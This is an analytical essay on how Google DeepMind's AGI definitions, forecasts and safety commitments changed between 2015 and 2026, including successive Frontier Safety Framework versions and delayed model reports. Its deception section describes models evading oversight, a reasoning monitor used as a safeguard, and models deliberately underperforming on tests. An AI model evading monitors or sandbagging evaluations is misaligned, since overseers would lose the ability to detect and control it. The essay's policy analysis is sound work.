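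The DeepMind Institute, the lab's essay site, opened on 16 September 2026. Its front page introduces it with the words "As we near AGI". Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, direct it. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they defined AGI in their launch essay as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They wrote that present systems still failed at some basic tasks but that they expected "those gaps to be closed soon". They also named loss of control over self-improving systems as a future danger.

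| Date | Source | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dragan and colleagues, on the blog | At least human ability at most cognitive tasks |
| April 2025 | The accompanying paper | The level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| June 2026 | *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper from the lab | Human-level general intelligence, with no exact threshold |
| September 2026 | The Institute's launch essay | All the cognitive capabilities of the human brain |

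The change from "most" to "all" makes the definition stricter. A system that surpassed people at nearly everything but could not learn a new job over several months might meet the 2025 definition but would not meet the September 2026 one. Legg signed both statements, though with different co-authors in 2026, so a change of author can't fully explain the difference.

The stricter wording also makes it easier to reject a rival's claim to have built AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times interview. He relied on OpenAI's definition rather than his own, arguing that Astra also fell short of its requirement that a system do most economically valuable cognitive work.

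The Institute's writers do not all picture AGI the same way. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. If so, a test of one model's abilities could miss it. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), published in November, went much further than any post from 2017. It discussed superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually everything, and set out four routes to it: larger models and more data, new technical approaches, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself.

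These essays are weaker evidence of company policy than a blog post. A notice on the Institute's site says that they reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view", which gives the researchers more freedom. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who wrote the April 2025 post with two colleagues, used one of the first essays to criticise a "worrying" decline in how openly GPT-6 Astra shows its reasoning, 凤凰网 reports. A month later, Dragan used the company's blog to write about the safety of Google's own new model, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). If the lab's blog now mentions AGI less often, that may be because its authors are publishing elsewhere.

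### Whose forecast changed?

Legg's forecast is the best check on whether the lab's language changed because its beliefs did. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026 he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is less than the Institute's definition requires. His date has barely changed in fifteen years, so in his case the greater urgency of recent posts mostly reflects the date getting closer.

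Hassabis seems to expect AGI sooner than he used to. In March 2025 he told NBC News that it would probably arrive in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. By July 2026, according to 虎嗅网, he was saying it might take three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. His latest date moved up by almost four years, and his earliest by less than one.

Commercial pressure also grew after ChatGPT's success. Google tied its future much more closely to the lab, whose researchers lost some of their freedom to pursue pure science. By 2025 the blog's readers included regulators and customers, and saying nothing about AGI would have been harder to defend.

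### Is AI speeding up the lab's own work?

Two statements from late 2026 show how much the lab's account can depend on the occasion. In October, Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on its new flagship model. The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, a finding Decrypt summarised in the headline *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, though Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

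On 29 November Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though it can suggest a machine redesigning itself without people.

The News International, citing the Argon report, says that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code and that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

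The two statements can both be true. If each new advance takes more work than the last, AI could supply the extra work, and so be a major cause of the lab's progress, while capabilities kept rising at their old rate. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining why the lab was releasing models more often, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and a company can do that without making each model a bigger improvement.

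The two accounts differ more in how they explain the recent gains. The October report credits computing power and investment for Argon's unusually high score, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit to AI. Each answer suited its setting, because evidence of rapid self-improvement would call for stronger precautions in a safety report but makes the lab sound ahead in an interview about new products. The report is the better source on whether progress is accelerating, because it refers to an index measured over time, although the lab designed that index and chose how to interpret it. A more convincing test would be to give similar research tasks to teams with and without the latest AI tools and compare how far each team got.

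## Which safety promises did the blog make, and were they kept?

The lab has done worst on its plainest promises. DeepMind told the public that hospital patients' data would stay separate from Google, then moved the team that handled the data into Google. Google promised not to build AI for weapons, then deleted the promise less than seven years later. The Frontier Safety Framework is still in force and is stricter in some ways than it was, but the lab worded much of it as aims, and later versions dropped some details that would have helped outsiders check it.

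### Patient data

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service, began sharing patient data with DeepMind to develop Streams, an app that warned doctors and nurses when blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage. In 2016, as criticism of the agreement grew, DeepMind promised that the data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

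In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test the app. Patients would not have expected this use, and the trust had not told them enough about it. The regulator required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the work and commission an audit, but did not fine it. The finding was against the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust was legally in charge of the data.

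In one of the blog's frankest admissions, Suleyman and Dominic King, who led the health team's clinical work, wrote that they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. They had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and had paid too little attention to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced on the blog that the Streams team would join Google. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free agreement, called the move "trust demolition", because DeepMind had repeatedly promised to keep health data away from Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that moving the team did not change what anyone could do with it.

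No public evidence has emerged that Google combined the records with its users' accounts, so the promise seems to have been kept in its narrow sense. But many people had taken it to mean that Google would not run Streams at all, and Google later did. The transfer to Google also ended DeepMind's panel of independent reviewers for its health work. Google began shutting Streams down in 2021.

### The first Frontier Safety Framework

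The lab's main safety promises now concern the models themselves. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the framework on the blog on 17 May 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul. It set out a procedure for testing models for dangerous abilities, the idea behind the 2023 early-warning post. They wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of the models of the day and that they aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025.

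Under version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the lab would first identify how a model could cause severe harm in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. For each route to harm, it would then set a Critical Capability Level, the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to that harm. The framework started with seven levels. A model would reach one of them if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat.

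The lab would then test its models often enough to get a warning before they reached a threshold. It aimed to test them after every sixfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines a model's size, training data, computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The warning had to come early because a model could cross a threshold between two rounds of tests.

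Suppose a model would become dangerous at 30 units of effective compute, and the lab tests it at 1, 6 and 36 units. A test that detects only the dangerous ability itself would find nothing at 6 units, and by 36 the model would already be dangerous. The lab therefore wanted tests that a model would pass before it came within a factor of six of the threshold, which here means by 5 units. The lab would then get a warning at 6 units, before the model became dangerous.

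When that happened, the lab would draw up a response using two kinds of protection. Security measures would make the model's weights harder to steal, and deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, would stop users from accessing the dangerous ability. The lab described five levels of security measures and four of deployment measures, but did not say which level applied to which threshold. If the protections were not ready in time, the lab would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it did not guarantee a pause.

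*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a 2024 review, called the document "weak and unambitious". DeepMind left wider gaps between tests than Anthropic, which planned to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, or OpenAI, which planned to test after every twofold rise. The method assumes that abilities improve fairly smoothly as compute grows, so a sudden jump between tests could carry a model past both the alarm and the threshold. The review also objected that the lab had set some thresholds extremely high, had no plan linking dangers to protections, and never used the word "commit". Albergotti (2024) noted in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the lab had said little about how it would run the tests.

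These criticisms were mostly fair, though the lab had called the framework exploratory, and even the harsh review described any framework as far better than none. By its own account, the lab also met the deadline it had set. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the February post announcing version 2.0, reported that the lab had built the framework into its evaluation of models such as Gemini 2.0.

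### How the thresholds for AI research changed

Machine learning research is a useful area to follow through the later versions because an AI that speeds up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. The lab has always had two thresholds for this area.

| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Security recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Could significantly speed up research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour | None specified |
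| 2.0, February 2025 | Can speed up AI development, or has done so, making progress substantially faster (for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate) | Can automate all of it at a cost competitive with people using AI tools | Level 3 for the lower threshold, level 4 for the higher |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost | Levels 3 and 4 |
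| 3.1, April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Levels 3 and 4 |

The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 3 includes measures to stop any employee acting alone from accessing the weights, and level 4 adds further isolation of the weights and stronger protection for data centres. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended a level for each threshold, which addressed one of the main complaints about version 1.0.

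The lower threshold became harder for outsiders to apply. In 2024 it described what a model could do, but since September 2025 it has described something that has already happened. The numerical examples are also gone. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) justifies relying on the lab's own experience on the grounds that no outside group was likely to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than Google itself. This reasoning is sensible, but it leaves the company to judge whether its progress has become "substantially" faster. The steady capability index in Google's October 2026 report therefore matters for safety as well as publicity, because a clear acceleration caused by AI would have put the lab at this threshold and called for level 3 security.

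The testing schedule also became looser. In version 2.0, the lab dropped the sixfold and three-month intervals and said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.0 called for a full risk assessment for a model's first release outside the company, and another for later versions with important new abilities. This is easier to follow than "regularly", but a model that speeds up research may pose a risk inside the lab months before anyone else can use it.

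Version 3.0 partly dealt with that problem. Once a model had reached a research threshold, the lab would need an approved safety case before using it widely inside the company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 2.0 had required one only for general release.

The language about pausing, however, became weaker. In version 2.0, the response to an alarm "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 3.0 has no equivalent sentence. The company must still approve a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a threshold, but it can keep developing the model if it judges the security adequate.

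Much still depends on what competitors do. The lab wrote in version 2.0 that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The lab later deleted that wording, but version 3.0 allows it to count a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to accept more risk. One more model with a dangerous ability may add little harm if that ability is already freely available, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

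### Deception and the 2026 revision

Version 2.0 was the first to cover what the lab called deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The lab set two thresholds. A model would reach the first when it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that the lab could no longer rule out a serious loss of control. To protect against this, the lab proposed an automated monitor that read the model's written reasoning. A model would reach the second when this monitoring was not enough, and the lab had no remedy for that beyond more research.

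In version 3.0 the lab added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also described its approach to misalignment as "illustrative only", so reaching a misalignment threshold would not trigger any set requirement.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other, "Stealth and Situational Awareness", has almost the same definition as the old first threshold for deception. The lab therefore moved this danger from its "critical" category to a lower one. The framework also no longer included the second threshold, for models that monitoring can't catch.

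This may still be stricter in practice. The old thresholds were only illustrations, but a model that reaches the tracked level must now go through periodic risk assessments that include its use inside Google. Dropping the second threshold is harder to defend, because it described the case in which the main safeguard fails.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal review by a member of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the tracked levels as a way to manage risks before they become severe. It also approved of the higher security standard for misuse thresholds, which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. But it found outside accountability limited. The lab does not say when it would bring in external experts, what it would show them, or who inside the company can block a release. Version 2.0 did name the councils that would approve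 a response, such as the lab's AGI Safety Council.

The review also noted that version 3.1 was the only one without its own announcement, and that it refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". The wording seems to have changed in version 3.0, which refers only to Google. The change makes sense for a policy that covers the whole company's products, but it makes the extent of the lab's authority over the decisions less clear.

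### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, seven weeks after version 2.0 of the framework. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced it on the company blog on 25 March 2025 in *Gemini 2.5*, describing it as an "experimental" version that led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days Google had opened the model to all users of its free service, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

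The framework did not promise the public any test results, but Google had made such promises elsewhere. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on major new models more powerful than existing ones. That October it accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7. In Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in them.

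Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card showed how often the model broke content rules compared with an older Gemini model. It also listed the framework's tests among those Google had run, but gave no results for them. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy group, who called the document "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing. Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

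The missing results appeared on 28 April, 34 days after the release. TIME reports that they showed significant improvement in areas such as hacking, but not to a dangerous level. A longer technical report followed in late June.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they wanted a fixed timetable for future safety reports and the names of the outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model, but it told TIME that the institute received the model only after its release.

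Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, had explained the delay to TechCrunch on 3 April. She said that an experimental release was a limited way to collect feedback, that Google had already done safety tests, and that a model card would follow with the full launch. This would be a good reason to delay the card if only a few hundred testers had access, but anyone could use the model.

The framework had the same loophole. Version 2.0 required a safety case only before "general availability", which the lab defined as a public release for production use without significant restrictions. An experimental release could fall outside that definition even if the model had reached a dangerous threshold. Version 3.0, published less than a month after the parliamentarians' letter, referred to "external deployments" instead. Version 3.1 defines these as any release outside Google, with possible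 exceptions for small private trials. This change closes most of the gap for safety reviews, but it does not require the lab to publish the results by release day.

In April, Google also promised in the model card to publish reports on dangerous abilities "at regular cadences". The opening note of the version updated on 9 May, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), no longer included this promise and said only that Google might update its cards from time to time.

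### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google was much quicker to publish safety documents for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, linked to the model card on the day Google released the model in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on the most serious risks, is dated the same month.

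Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026. Dragan and Popa published their post about its safety the same day, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives that date for Argon's card too. Google's accompanying October report assesses the model against critical and tracked levels, and has sections on independent testing and on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. This is far more than Google published with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

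The record for Gemini 4 Carbon is less clear. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. The lab's list of model cards has no entry between Argon's on 13 October and one dated 5 November. Google may have covered Carbon in another document, and since 2025 its policy has been to publish one detailed technical report per model family. Bankston had warned that this policy could leave out specialised versions that behave differently from the original. Carbon's greater strength and new cybersecurity abilities are good reasons to publish fresh results.

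### Weapons

Google made its promise about weapons in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. In a post on the company blog, Pichai listed applications of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that broke international norms. The promise covered DeepMind as part of Google.

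On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 AI principles with new ones that had no list of banned applications. The new principles call for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The 2018 list had banned weapons and, as a separate item, uses that violated international law. International law allows many kinds of weapon, so the new principles permit weapons work that the 2018 list excluded.

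Hassabis and Manyika announced the new principles on Google's company blog, in a post about its annual report on responsible AI. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security". They did not mention that the company had dropped its weapons pledge. Readers learned that from the press.

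Their argument explains why Google might want to work with armed forces, but the 2018 principles already allowed that. Pichai had written that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google needed to remove the pledge only if it wanted the option of working on weapons or something close to them. Pichai had also said that the company would adapt its approach as it learned, so Google could argue that the pledge was never permanent, though he attached no such condition to the ban itself.

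The lab published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework on its own blog the same day. It promised stronger security and said that Google's AI Principles would continue to guide its work, but did not mention that the principles had just changed.
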